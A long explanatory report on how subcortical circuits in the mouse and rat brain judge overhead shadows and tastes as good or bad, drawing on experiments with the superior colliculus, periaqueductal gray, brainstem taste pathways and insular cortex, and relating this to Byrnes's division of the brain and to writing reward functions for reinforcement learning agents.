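# How the hypothalamus and brainstem judge situations good or bad, and what this means for designing reward functions

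## Two kinds of perception: modelling the world and judging it

Animals use their senses to find out what is around them and whether it is good or bad for them. In mammals, the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, does much of the recognising, and it learns to do so over the animal's lifetime. Much of the judging starts in smaller, deeper structures, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where some circuits react appropriately to a bitter taste or an approaching predator on the first encounter. How recognising and judging fit together interests both neuroscientists and people who build artificial agents that learn from reward. These builders have to specify in advance which situations count as good, and animals have evolved a solution to a similar problem.

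When a dark shape grows overhead, signals leave the eyes of a mouse in the open by more than one route. One route leads to the visual cortex, where neurons come to represent a moving object of some size and shape. Another leads to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure from which signals can trigger an escape. Mice and rats may start to flee or freeze within 250 milliseconds. The review *The neural circuits of innate fear* treats this short delay as a sign that little processing lies between the eye and the brainstem's defence systems, at least for the immediate reaction.

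### The parts of the brain involved

The cortex gets most of its sensory input through the thalamus, a relay near the middle of the brain. In this report, "thalamocortical perception" means the cortex's learned recognition and modelling of the world from that input. The hypothalamus, a small region just beneath the thalamus, monitors bodily needs and drives eating, drinking, mating and defence. The brainstem, which consists of the midbrain, pons and medulla, links the brain to the spinal cord and contains circuits for reflexes, vital functions such as breathing, and basic sensory processing. The amygdala lies inside the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and plays a large part in learning about threats.

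More than 90% of the output neurons of the rodent retina send fibres to the superior colliculus, according to *The tectum/superior colliculus as the vertebrate solution for spatial sensory integration* (Isa, Marquez-Legorreta and colleagues, 2021). Its upper layers hold a map of visual space, deeper layers receive input from the other senses, and a map of movements lies at the bottom. The layers are aligned, so activity at one spot can both mark where something is and help turn the animal towards it or away. In the lamprey, a jawless fish from the oldest surviving group of vertebrates, the shortest path from eye to muscle has only three synapses before the motor neurons fire.

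Both the cortical and the collicular routes can pass through the thalamus. Isa and colleagues describe two pathways from the retina to the cortex. One runs through the thalamus to the visual cortex and seems to serve the recognition of objects. The other runs through the colliculus and then a different part of the thalamus before reaching the cortex, and seems to serve the location and motion of targets. In mice, signals also travel from the colliculus to the amygdala, through either the thalamus or a small midbrain nucleus. "Subcortical" therefore describes a route that can work without the cortex, though it may still pass through the thalamus.

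Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex show that such routes can guide behaviour by themselves. They report seeing nothing in the affected part of the visual field, yet when pressed to try, they can move their eyes to a target there or avoid an obstacle. This is called blindsight, and in monkeys with similar damage, inactivating the colliculus impairs the ability. The colliculus does more than produce reflexes, since inactivating it in intact monkeys impairs their choice of a target among distractors, as Isa and colleagues also report. Its direct connection to dopamine neurons in the midbrain, found in lampreys, rodents, cats and monkeys, may be more relevant here. Dopamine neurons help to drive learning from reward, so a visual event could in principle affect this learning without involving the cortex.

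### What counts as valence

Valence is how good or bad a situation is for an animal, as shown by whether the animal approaches it, avoids it, or works to obtain or end it. Innate valence is the valence a stimulus has before the animal has learned anything about it.

The simplest way to measure whether an animal judges something good or bad is to watch whether it moves towards the thing or away from it. In a real-time place preference test, the animal moves freely between two chambers, and the experimenter delivers a stimulus only while it is in one of them, then compares the time it spends in each. In a conditioned version, the experimenter first pairs the stimulus with a chamber and later lets the animal choose between the two, so the result depends on what the animal remembers. Other tests require the animal to do something arbitrary, such as poking its nose into a hole, to start or stop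 the stimulus. The stimulus in these tests is often a pulse of light that switches on a chosen group of neurons, which the experimenters have genetically altered to respond to light.

The tests complement one another. The mouse study *Reward and aversion processing by input-defined parallel nucleus accumbens circuits in mice* compared two groups of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, a forebrain structure involved in choosing actions. Mice readily learned to poke their noses to activate the neurons that receive input from the amygdala, but not those that receive input from a certain nucleus of the thalamus. That failure alone could have meant that activating the thalamus-fed neurons was either unpleasant or neutral. The two-chamber test showed that it was unpleasant, because the mice avoided the chamber where those neurons were activated.

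A reflex alone passes none of these tests. A knee jerking under a doctor's hammer isn't a judgement that the tap is good or bad, and the same goes for more elaborate behaviour. Mice groom themselves under stress, for instance, but the grooming alone doesn't reveal whether they are in a bad state or feeling relief from one. To find out, *A limbic circuitry involved in emotional stress-induced grooming* used a place preference test on mice that were made to groom by stimulating part of the septum, a region deep in the forebrain. Because a mouse that stops to groom also stays where it is, the study subtracted the grooming time and added a conditioned test. The mice preferred the side paired with stimulation in both tests, so this particular grooming went with a positive state.

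Place preference can also show roughly how strongly an animal values something. In *Dopaminergic Neurons in Zona Incerta Drives Appetitive Self‐Grooming*, mice that had gone six hours without food kept choosing the side where light activated a group of dopamine neurons, although the food was on the other side, and they ate less as a result. A null result needs more careful interpretation, because preference can depend on how hungry the animal is. In *Appetite controlled by a cholecystokinin nucleus of the solitary tract to hypothalamus*, fed mice showed no preference for stimulation of a pathway from the brainstem to the hypothalamus, but mice deprived of food sought it out.

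A mouse that runs from an overhead shadow hasn't necessarily judged it to be bad. A fixed connection from a shape detector to the leg muscles would produce the same run without giving the rest of the brain any evaluation to learn from. One way to tell the difference is to test whether the animal can learn from the shadow. In *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning*, Han, Suh and Han (2025) trained mice to freeze at a tone by pairing it with an expanding dark disc. When they silenced a group of neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, in the brainstem, the mice still froze at the disc but failed to learn about the tone. The reaction and the evaluation evidently depend on partly different neurons, and the evaluation is the part that matters for a comparison with reward.

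### Valence and feeling

In psychology, valence often refers to experience. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* cites a common definition in which affect is how a person feels at a given moment and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant that feeling is. The behavioural definition leaves out the feeling. Neuroscientists disagree sharply about where feelings come from, as Joseph LeDoux and Jaak Panksepp did, so it is worth keeping the two definitions separate.

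LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, argues that mammals inherit a "defensive survival circuit", which detects threats and starts defensive behaviour along with the bodily changes that support it. Conscious fear, on his view, is produced separately by cognitive circuits in the cortex. Information about a threat goes to both the amygdala, which controls the behaviour, and the cortex, which assembles the feeling, and people then mistake the feeling for the cause of the behaviour. In experiments he cites, threatening images shown too briefly to be noticed activated the amygdala and produced bodily responses in people who reported no fear. Patients with amygdala damage can still have emotional experiences under some conditions.

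In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp (2011) argues that the feelings themselves arise below the cortex. He describes seven subcortical emotional systems, which he calls seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. Electrically stimulating these systems produces coherent emotional behaviour. The stimulation also works as a reward or punishment, since animals learn to get more of it or to escape it. The emotional behaviour survives when surgeons remove the neocortex (the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex) early in life. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* adds that rats without a cortex still find subcortical stimulation rewarding.

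This is good evidence that valence in the behavioural sense does not require the neocortex. To infer feeling from it, we must also assume that whatever works as a reward or a punishment is felt. Panksepp accepts this assumption and argues that nobody has shown rewards and punishments in humans to be typically unconscious. LeDoux's evidence from unnoticed images casts some doubt on the assumption, but it concerns bodily responses, not anything the subjects worked to obtain. Panksepp's human evidence is also limited, because the people who describe what brain stimulation feels like generally have a cortex, so their reports do not show whether feeling requires one. LeDoux relies heavily on verbal report, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* objects that this excludes animals, infants and people who have lost their speech. The dispute may be hard to settle. From here on, this report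 discusses valence in the behavioural sense, which does not depend on who is right.

### Reward functions and value functions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) improves by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number for how good or bad its present situation is. The agent then learns a value function, which predicts future reward, by correcting its predictions against the rewards it receives.

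AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind built to play board games, gets a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Those rewards come only at the end of a game, so its moves are guided by a learned estimate of how the game is likely to turn out from each position. Swapping the signs of the rewards would take a change to a line or so of code, but it would redirect everything the program learns. With the same learning algorithm and the same amount of practice, AlphaZero would become superb at losing. In Othello, where the player with more discs at the end wins, it would learn to finish with fewer.

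An animal's brain has to use the state of its body and senses to work out whether things are going well, because it has no exact rules like those that determine who has won a board game. Neuroscientists call the built-in results of this process primary rewards, or innate drives.

### Byrnes's division of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, has proposed that this division of labour runs through the whole brain. His Learning Subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. He includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which together with some smaller parts make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The wiring plan and learning rules can still be innate, much as an engineer fixes the architecture of a neural network before training it. The Steering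 Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch. It supplies the primary rewards that train the Learning Subsystem and runs some innate reactions by itself. Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, uses the theory to explain how different rewards lead squirrels to learn to bury nuts and humans to learn social deception, using learning machinery with much the same layout.

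On this account, each subsystem needs its own sensory processing, because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons in a learned model will represent a predator. According to Byrnes, the Learning Subsystem processes vision in the visual cortex and taste in the gustatory cortex, while the Steering Subsystem uses the superior colliculus for vision and the gustatory nucleus of the medulla for taste. The Learning Subsystem processes smell in the piriform cortex, the amygdala and elsewhere. The Steering Subsystem seems to receive smell information through an obscure pathway that starts at the "necklace glomeruli", a ring of small structures in the olfactory bulb.

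All of this is a hypothesis, and Marblestone is sympathetic to it but calls it far from validated in its details. As evidence for it, he cites a survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is what we would expect if evolution had built many special-purpose circuits there. This evidence is suggestive at best, since regions that keep an animal breathing and warm might need varied cells anyway.

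Smell also makes it hard to draw the line between the two kinds of perception. *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* reports that part of the amygdala in mice has a front-to-back axis for valence, with circuits that support attraction to smells and avoidance of them. Byrnes, however, counts the amygdala among the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. This part of it may instead belong with the parts that make innate judgments, or it may receive those judgments from elsewhere.

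The systems that model the world and judge it are also connected. Merker (2013), in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, stresses that every area of the cortex sends fibres down to subcortical targets. Byrnes's theory needs these connections to explain how a person can feel ashamed in front of a respected colleague, since no innate circuit contains the concept of a colleague.

Byrnes's main addition to LeDoux and Panksepp is an account of learning. Panksepp's seven systems are roughly where Byrnes locates steering, and animals will work to have them stimulated, as one would expect if they were a source of primary reward. LeDoux's survival circuits match Byrnes's account less closely because they centre on the amygdala. But the threats in LeDoux's experiments were mostly tones that the rats had learned to fear, so his results are compatible with an amygdala that learns.

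The proposal also resembles the "triune brain", a discredited idea that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean began to popularise in the 1960s. In MacLean's account, evolution stacked a limbic system on top of a reptilian core and then added the neocortex last. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* rejects this as outdated and inaccurate. One problem is that the neocortex was not a late addition. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces its ancestry back to the earliest vertebrates, and lampreys already have a thalamus that takes input from both the eye and the tectum (their version of the colliculus) and passes signals on to the pallium, the forebrain region that gave rise to the mammalian cortex. Byrnes sorts brain parts by whether they learn from scratch, whatever their age, so he separates the amygdala from the hypothalamus, which MacLean had put together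 in the limbic layer. In his version, the earliest vertebrates had a simple learner and a simple steering system side by side, and both have grown more elaborate since.

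## An overhead shadow: threat detection in the mouse midbrain

Mice can detect a hawk or an owl in time only by seeing it, and a mouse that is caught is unlikely to survive to learn from the mistake. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, looked for a built-in defence by putting mice in a box with a monitor over most of the ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. The screen stayed grey for ten minutes. Then a black disc appeared directly above the mouse, grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in 250 milliseconds, and stayed that size for another 250 milliseconds. (A fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees.) The disc repeated 15 times with half-second pauses.

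Most of the ten mice ran to the nest. Three of them set off within 250 milliseconds, before the disc had finished growing. The mice that didn't run froze, often for as long as the discs kept coming. Mice also stopped rearing up on their hind legs, which they normally do when they explore. The reaction appeared the first time a mouse saw the disc.

### What triggers the reaction

Yilmaz and Meister then varied the stimulus to find out which features mattered. No mouse fled within a second when a white disc expanded on the same grey background, when a disc darkened without growing, or when a white disc shrank, which produces a dark edge that moves inwards. The expanding black disc had no effect when shown on a monitor below the floor. Some mice did go to the nest during the controls shown on the ceiling, but less often and much later than when the black disc expanded overhead. Each mouse saw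 the black disc last, so getting used to the display would have weakened its response to the black disc more than to the controls.

The disc's expansion speed also mattered. Of the speeds tested, from 0.35 to 350 degrees per second, only 35 degrees per second produced flights within a second. The fastest disc triggered flight moderately well but after a longer delay, and the slow ones did not trigger it. A moving pattern behind the disc also made quick flights rarer. The trigger is therefore something dark, with no features resembling a wing or a beak, that expands overhead at about the right speed against a fairly still background.

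A mouse's response to the disc depends on its surroundings. In *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2015) left out the nest, and all eight mice froze, three of them after running to a corner. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice with a refuge escaped on 42 of 56 trials and froze on only 6. They escaped less often and more slowly when the disc was on a side wall, on 36 of 68 trials and with a median delay of 1.79 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for the overhead disc. Housing may also matter. Yilmaz and Meister's laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the work, and some of the Caltech mice froze, whereas the Harvard mice had fled every time.

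The reaction is innate in that a mouse needs no experience of the disc, but very young mice mostly lack it. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days did not escape. Their eyes had opened only a few days earlier, and they still walked slowly. Four of them froze, so some may have been able to detect the threat before they could run from it properly.

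### From the eye to the colliculus

The mouse retina contains about 20 kinds of circuit, each detecting a different feature of the scene. Yilmaz and Meister used the behaviour of their mice to guess which ones contribute to the defensive response. White discs failed to trigger it, which points to cells that respond when light decreases. Slow discs also failed, which favours cells that respond to rapid change. The effect of the moving background points to cells that go quiet when the whole image moves. One known type, the W3 cell, fits all three results and is concentrated in the lower part of the retina, which views the space above the animal. The match is tentative because they didn't record from any neurons, and they accept that the selectivity could arise deeper in the brain.

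All the candidate cells send fibres to the superior colliculus. The part of the colliculus nearest the midline maps the upper visual field. Wei and colleagues showed some mice discs overhead and others discs below, then looked in their brains for c-fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. Within the colliculus, the groups differed in the intermediate layers, near the midline.

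To test whether these neurons cause freezing, Wei and colleagues used a virus to add a protein that silences the neurons under light. While the light was on, the disc caused little freezing. On the next trial, with the light off, the mice froze. In other mice, the virus carried a protein that activates neurons. Activating the same part of the colliculus without showing the disc made these mice freeze for 57 seconds on average and slowed their hearts by about 10%. Afterwards they cowered in a corner and avoided open space. Activating neurons further from the midline did not have these effects.

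In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) recorded from parvalbumin-containing neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus while anaesthetised mice faced a virtual football. A ball of diameter D at distance d fills a visual angle of 2 arctan(D/2d), so a ball approaching at constant speed seems to grow slowly at first and then very fast. The neurons responded to movement in every direction tested, but most strongly when the ball was on a collision course with the eye, and their activity peaked close to the moment the ball would have hit. Since the mice were anaesthetised, this part of the detection evidently doesn't require wakefulness.

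Shang and colleagues also blocked the output of these neurons with tetanus toxin. The treated mice fled more slowly and froze less completely, but 17 of 27 still fled and then froze, compared with 19 of 27 untreated mice. Shang and colleagues call the neurons "essential", which seems too strong. Either other neurons in the colliculus can start the reaction or the toxin missed some of its targets.

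### Separate routes for fleeing and freezing

Signals leave the colliculus by several routes. Wei and colleagues traced one to the lateral posterior nucleus of the thalamus and from there to the amygdala. Activating the colliculus with light made some amygdala neurons fire after about 13 milliseconds on average, and after as few as 6. Activating only the fibres from the colliculus to this part of the thalamus made mice freeze. When the experimenters silenced the amygdala with a drug, light in the colliculus no longer made any of the seven mice freeze. The effect returned a day later. The amygdala neurons kept firing after the light stopped, but the collicular neurons did not. Wei and colleagues conclude that the colliculus switches the defensive state on and the amygdala sustains it. But the drug test used light in place of the disc, so it doesn't show that a mouse's reaction to an actual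 shadow depends on the amygdala to the same extent.

Shang and colleagues compared this thalamic route with another that runs from the colliculus to the parabigeminal nucleus, a small group of neurons in the midbrain. Of the 58 ordinary mice they tested with the disc, 44 fled and then froze, while 14 froze without fleeing. Each mouse tended to respond the same way on repeated trials. When the researchers activated the parabigeminal route with light, mice also fled and then froze, bolting after about a tenth of a second and running for about a second. Activating the thalamic route made them freeze immediately.

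When the parabigeminal nucleus was silenced on both sides, no mouse fled from the disc. When the thalamic nucleus was silenced, every mouse fled and then froze. Shang and colleagues infer that the two routes compete, and a further experiment supports this. Making neurons in the parabigeminal nucleus more excitable raised the share of mice that fled from 67% to 100%, while making those in the thalamic nucleus more excitable raised the share that only froze from 27% to 60%.

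It's less clear what decides the competition in an ordinary mouse. The disc activated both nuclei, and their activity looked much the same whether the mouse fled or froze. The parabigeminal route itself is also in some doubt. *A specialized reciprocal connectivity suggests a link between the mechanisms* describes tight connections in both directions between the parabigeminal nucleus and the colliculus, which also has its own fibres running down to the brainstem areas that produce defence. Activating the parabigeminal nucleus may therefore cause escape partly by exciting the colliculus again.

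### A threshold for escape

One of those brainstem areas is the periaqueductal gray, which surrounds a fluid-filled canal in the midbrain and triggers defensive behaviour. In *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2019) describe a very short path to it, in which the retina connects directly to the colliculus, and the colliculus directly to the periaqueductal gray. Their laboratory in London ran experiments on what happens at the second connection.

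When the experimenters varied the contrast of the disc, mice fled more often, sooner and faster from a dark disc than from a faint one. In the deep layers of the colliculus near the midline, the activity of excitatory neurons reflected how strong the threat was and predicted whether the mouse would flee. In the upper (dorsal) part of the periaqueductal gray, neurons' activity reflected only the choice to escape and how vigorously the mouse escaped. These neurons were much less active when a mouse ran at a similar speed while looking for food, so they weren't simply producing running.

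The link between the two areas helps to explain how a graded signal becomes an all-or-nothing decision. Each connection from a collicular neuron to a neuron in the periaqueductal gray is weak and often fails to transmit, so a little activity in the colliculus isn't enough to make those neurons fire. Strong activity amplifies itself and lasts longer because neurons in the colliculus also excite one another, and the connections to the periaqueductal gray briefly strengthen with repeated use. Together these effects make the neurons in the periaqueductal gray fire. A simple model based on the distance between the level of threat and a threshold could account for both the likelihood and the vigour of escape.

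The silencing experiments fit this account. Silencing the dorsal periaqueductal gray made mice freeze at the disc instead of running. Silencing the part of the colliculus near the midline mostly prevented both reactions. Blocking just the connection between the two areas also stopped the escape. Silencing the primary visual cortex or the amygdala, in four mice each, made no clear difference to how often mice fled, although they fled less vigorously. The cortex evidently can influence this reaction but isn't necessary for it. *The neural circuits of innate fear* describes one way it might exert that influence, through neurons in the visual cortex that send fibres to the colliculus.

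The same laboratory silenced the parabigeminal nucleus in three mice and found no effect on escapes triggered by activating the colliculus. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Shang and colleagues, whose mice stopped fleeing altogether when that nucleus was silenced. However, three mice is a small sample, and the methods differed. The laboratory used a short-acting drug and triggered escape with light, while Shang and colleagues used a long-acting toxin and a real disc. The evidence that escape depends on the colliculus and the periaqueductal gray is stronger than the evidence for any particular indirect route between them.

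The threshold also seems to be adjustable. In *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) argue that continuously firing inhibitory neurons in the same area control escape. By adjusting this inhibition, other parts of the brain could make escape easier or harder without changing how the colliculus detects a threat. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, where the group works, suggests that the threshold might be too low in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, but this is a conjecture.

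### Judgement or reflex?

Yilmaz and Meister suggest the reaction can be viewed as a reflex, since it is fast and reliable and appears on first exposure. Evans and colleagues treat it as closer to a decision. They divide threat detection into a perceptual component (is the stimulus there?) and a value component (is it threatening?), both of which have to come before the choice of what to do.

Detecting the disc and judging it a threat are difficult to separate in this circuit. A faint disc is harder to see than a dark one, and it may also be less threatening once seen, so collicular activity that rises with contrast could reflect either visibility or threat. The early stages may not separate the two at all. A cell that responds best to dark things expanding overhead is already selective for danger, and there may be no earlier, neutral signal for "disc" that a later stage marks as bad.

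Evans and colleagues stress how flexible escape is. Field studies support the idea that animals flee only when they would lose more by staying than by leaving, so a good feeding patch or a nearby shelter can delay their escape. Escape could still be a reflex, though, because a reflex can have an adjustable threshold. Crayfish, for example, flick their tails to escape from an overhead shadow less often when they haven't eaten, and Evans and colleagues describe the tail flick as reflex-like.

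A better test is what the mouse does after the shadow has gone. In the London experiments, mice that had repeatedly met a dark expanding disc in one part of an arena later avoided that part. They spent about 5% of their time there, compared with 35% for mice that had never seen the disc, and visited about a fifth as often. This was probably partly because they explored less everywhere, covering only about half the usual distance. But they were also more likely to bolt when nothing was overhead, with spontaneous escapes rising from 3% to 12%.

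This resembles a conditioned place preference test with an unpleasant outcome. Together with Han, Suh and Han's tone experiment, it is good evidence that the shadow has negative valence in the behavioural sense. The immediate run may still be largely a reflex, with the evaluation happening alongside it.

It is less certain how that evaluation reaches the parts of the brain that learn. The colliculus connects to dopamine neurons, partly through fibres to the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain, but *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* reports that, at least in rats, this input comes from the part of the colliculus involved in approach. The connection is therefore better evidence that the colliculus can draw attention to something worth approaching than that it can signal a threat to the rest of the brain, so it may not be how a mouse learns to avoid a place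 where it saw a shadow.

The same article suggests two other sources for fast signals about escape, the periaqueductal gray and the parabrachial nucleus. The parabrachial nucleus is also where Han, Suh and Han blocked learning from the disc without stopping mice from freezing at it. The two lines of evidence agree quite well, although one is from rat anatomy and the other from mouse behaviour.

### How experience changes the reaction

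Mice soon stop fleeing from a shadow that never harms them. Shang and colleagues saw reactions weaken within three trials spaced a minute apart. This makes sense, because a mouse that fled from every harmless shadow would have little time to eat.

The change could happen at several points in the circuit. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* names the colliculus as a candidate because its response to the disc weakens with repetition, but notes that nobody had shown that this weakening is the same thing as learned suppression of escape. Sounds can also make mice flee, partly through a pathway from the auditory cortex that bypasses the colliculus. If the learning happens in the visual circuits, a mouse that has learned to ignore the shadow might still run from a loud noise.

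Mederos and colleagues (2025) found that mice needed certain areas of the visual cortex to learn to suppress their escape, but not to keep suppressing it once they had learned. The lasting change was in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus whose inhibitory neurons hold back escape. The cortex's learned model of the world can therefore make a lasting correction to an innate reaction.

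This is consistent with Byrnes's division of the brain, because an innate circuit can be useful before any learning and still change with experience.

It is harder to say whether the mouse has changed its judgement or only its behaviour. A mouse that stays put under the disc may no longer find it threatening, or may still find it unpleasant but not worth running from. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters often can't tell these apart, because they usually infer the threat from the behaviour. A place preference test after the mouse has stopped fleeing would help. If the mouse still avoided the side where the disc appeared, the learning would have suppressed the escape without changing the disc's valence.

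Experience can also make mice more cautious. In *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, mice that had received an inescapable electric shock began to escape from a threat at a greater distance. The experimenters recorded from 1,395 units (signals treated as single neurons) in the colliculus of 31 mice. About 80% of the units became more active around sudden bursts of speed, and most of these started to respond before the mouse accelerated. This pattern persisted three weeks after the shock. One bad event can evidently alter an innate defence for a long time, even if the event did not involve a shadow.

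### How evolution changes the reaction

Comparing species of deer mice can reveal what evolution adjusts in a circuit like this. Baier and colleagues (2025) compared two closely related species, in work described in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Decides to Flee or Freeze*. One lives in dense vegetation and flees at once from a threat, while the other lives in open fields and is more likely to freeze. This difference seems to suit their habitats, because a mouse among thick plants can reach cover quickly, while one in an open field has further to run and is easier to see when it moves.

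Baier and colleagues traced the difference to the dorsal periaqueductal gray, which is much more sensitive in the species that flees. When they dampened activity there with a drug, mice of that species needed a stronger threat before they would run, more like the open-field species. Evolution therefore seems to have changed the behaviour at a late stage in the circuit, where the brain turns a threat signal into action.

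A single threshold probably doesn't explain every difference between species. *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice*, which covers house mice and two species of deer mouse, distinguishes stopping, escaping, darting to safety and darting elsewhere. Some of these reactions may be controlled separately.

Freezing is also a defence, so the open-field mice still treat the shadow as a threat. Yilmaz and Meister suggest that freezing may work especially well against birds of prey, because it stops the movement and rustling that would give a mouse away. As far as this comparison shows, evolution has changed how the animal responds to an overhead threat but not its judgement that it is a threat. Changing that judgement would presumably mean changing an earlier stage, such as the detector in the retina or colliculus, or the signal that teaches the rest of the brain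 to avoid the place where the shadow appeared.

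## Sweet and bitter: taste without a cortex

Researchers can separate recognising from judging more easily in taste than in a mouse's response to an overhead disc, because they can train a mouse to report what it tastes and then compare the report with whether it keeps drinking. Sweetness usually signals energy and bitterness often signals poison, so a mammal benefits from reacting properly to both before learning anything about food.

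### From the tongue to the cortex

Cells on the tongue and palate detect five basic tastes: sweet, bitter, sour, salty and umami, the savoury taste of broth. Cranial nerves carry their signals into the brain at the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the medulla. In rodents, fibres then run to the parabrachial nucleus in the pons, where the pathway splits, as *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* describes. One branch leads through the thalamus to the gustatory cortex, which is part of the insula. The other leads to the amygdala and the hypothalamus, so taste signals can reach both without passing through the cortex. In primates, the fibres skip the parabrachial nucleus and run straight from the medulla to the thalamus, so some details found in rodents may not apply to people.

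An animal's reaction to a taste depends on which cells detect it, whatever the chemical. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* describes mice engineered to have a bitter receptor in their sweet-sensing cells. These mice were attracted to the bitter substance, so whatever makes sweetness good must lie in the wiring beyond those cells.

### Rats without a forebrain

In the 1970s Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren, at Rockefeller University, wanted to find out how much of its brain a rat needs to react to a taste. They couldn't use the usual measure, how much the animal eats, because rats with severe brain damage don't go to their food at all. Grill (2014), in *Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren*, recalls that they instead fitted a tube that delivered tiny amounts of liquid to the front of the rat's mouth, filmed its face and studied the film frame by frame. Normal rats responded to sugar with rhythmic tongue movements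 and swallowing. They responded to quinine, which is very bitter, with different movements that got the liquid out of the mouth.

Grill and Norgren then tested decerebrate rats, whose forebrains they had disconnected from the brainstem. These rats accepted and rejected tastes with much the same movements as normal rats, so the circuits in the lower brainstem are evidently enough to produce both reactions.

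The decerebrate rats swallowed sugar that arrived in their mouths but never went looking for it, and they neither ate nor drank by themselves. *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (Grill and Norgren, 1978) compared ten of them with twelve intact rats on simple tests of behaviour. The decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom, although a pinch on the tail or a squirt of water could make them run, jump and climb with good coordination.

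Decerebrate rats' reactions to taste weren't completely fixed. Grill and Norgren (1978) reported in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness* that these rats, when deprived of food, swallowed a taste they had rejected when full. The experimenters also repeatedly gave rats a new taste and then made them ill with lithium chloride. Intact rats began to reject the taste, but decerebrate rats kept accepting it. According to Grill, an intact rat that has been ill after tasting sugar reacts to sugar just as it would to quinine. The forebrain thus seems necessary for illness to change a taste's valence, although the brainstem can produce the movements that express the change.

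It's debatable whether a decerebrate rat's reactions amount to valence in the behavioural sense. The rat swallows sugar and expels quinine, but it doesn't approach or work for anything. The lithium experiment tested whether rats could learn about a taste, not whether a sweet taste could reward them for learning something else, which is hard to test in an animal that hardly moves.

A third group, the "thalamic" rats, kept the thalamus but had lost everything above and in front of it. They did better than decerebrate rats on several general tests, climbing their cages and examining objects almost normally, yet they rejected every taste, including sugar. Decerebrate rats accept sugar with even less brain left, so the thalamic rats' rejection can't be explained simply as an ability lost with the missing tissue. Grill infers that structures further forward can influence whether the brainstem accepts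 or rejects a taste, but in 2014 he still did not know which neurons do this.

There is some human evidence too. In 1973 Jacob Steiner described the faces newborn babies make when they taste sweet and bitter liquids. A few of the babies had anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain is missing, and they made much the same expressions as healthy babies. The condition is rare and these babies usually die within days, so the observations rest on a handful of cases. The amount of surviving brain tissue also varies from one baby to another. The rat experiments are better evidence for what the brainstem can do alone, because the experimenters chose where to cut.

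### Switching on the taste cortex

Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University has shown that the cortex can also drive attraction and aversion to tastes. In earlier imaging work, the laboratory found that the mouse insula has one field that responds to sweet tastes and another, about 2 mm further back, that responds to bitter ones. In *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015) used light to switch on neurons in one field or the other.

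In a conditioned place preference test, mice came to prefer a chamber where they had received light in the sweet field and to avoid one where they had received it in the bitter field. Moving the light to the other chamber reversed their preferences. Thirsty mice licked water far less when each lick switched on the bitter field, and under strong light they sometimes gagged or tried to clean their mouths. Mice that weren't very thirsty licked much more when licking switched on the sweet field. Light in the sweet field could also overcome their dislike of quinine.

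These mice had been tasting food all their lives, so their brains might have learned which cortical neurons went with good and bad tastes. Peng and colleagues therefore repeated the licking test in mice that lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to signal sweet or bitter. Without it, mice respond to sweet and bitter liquids as they do to water. Light in the bitter field still suppressed their licking and light in the sweet field still increased it, in groups of nine and ten mice. The link between these fields and the right behaviour doesn't seem to depend on having tasted sweet or bitter.

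Mice also use these fields to recognise tastes. The researchers trained mice to lick after one taste and hold back after the other, then silenced one field with a drug. With the bitter field silenced, mice could no longer reliably identify bitter but could still identify sweet, and silencing the sweet field had the opposite effect. Other mice learned to lick after tasting bitter quinine or slightly salty water and to hold back after tasting a sweetener. Mice like slightly salty water, so they couldn't solve this task by sorting pleasant tastes from unpleasant ones. When they tasted salty water while light activated the sweet field, they held back, as they would for something sweet.

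### Recognising a taste without liking it

Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, traced the fibres leaving the sweet and bitter fields. Those from the sweet field ended in the front of the basolateral amygdala, and most of those from the bitter field ended in the central amygdala. Activating the sweet endings made mice lick more at plain water, and activating the bitter endings made them stop. Strong activation could also reverse a mouse's response to a real taste, so that it turned away from a sweetener or drank quinine.

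The researchers then silenced the amygdala. Light in the sweet field no longer increased licking, and light in the bitter field no longer reduced it. When given real tastes, the mice lost much of their preference for sweet and their aversion to bitter.

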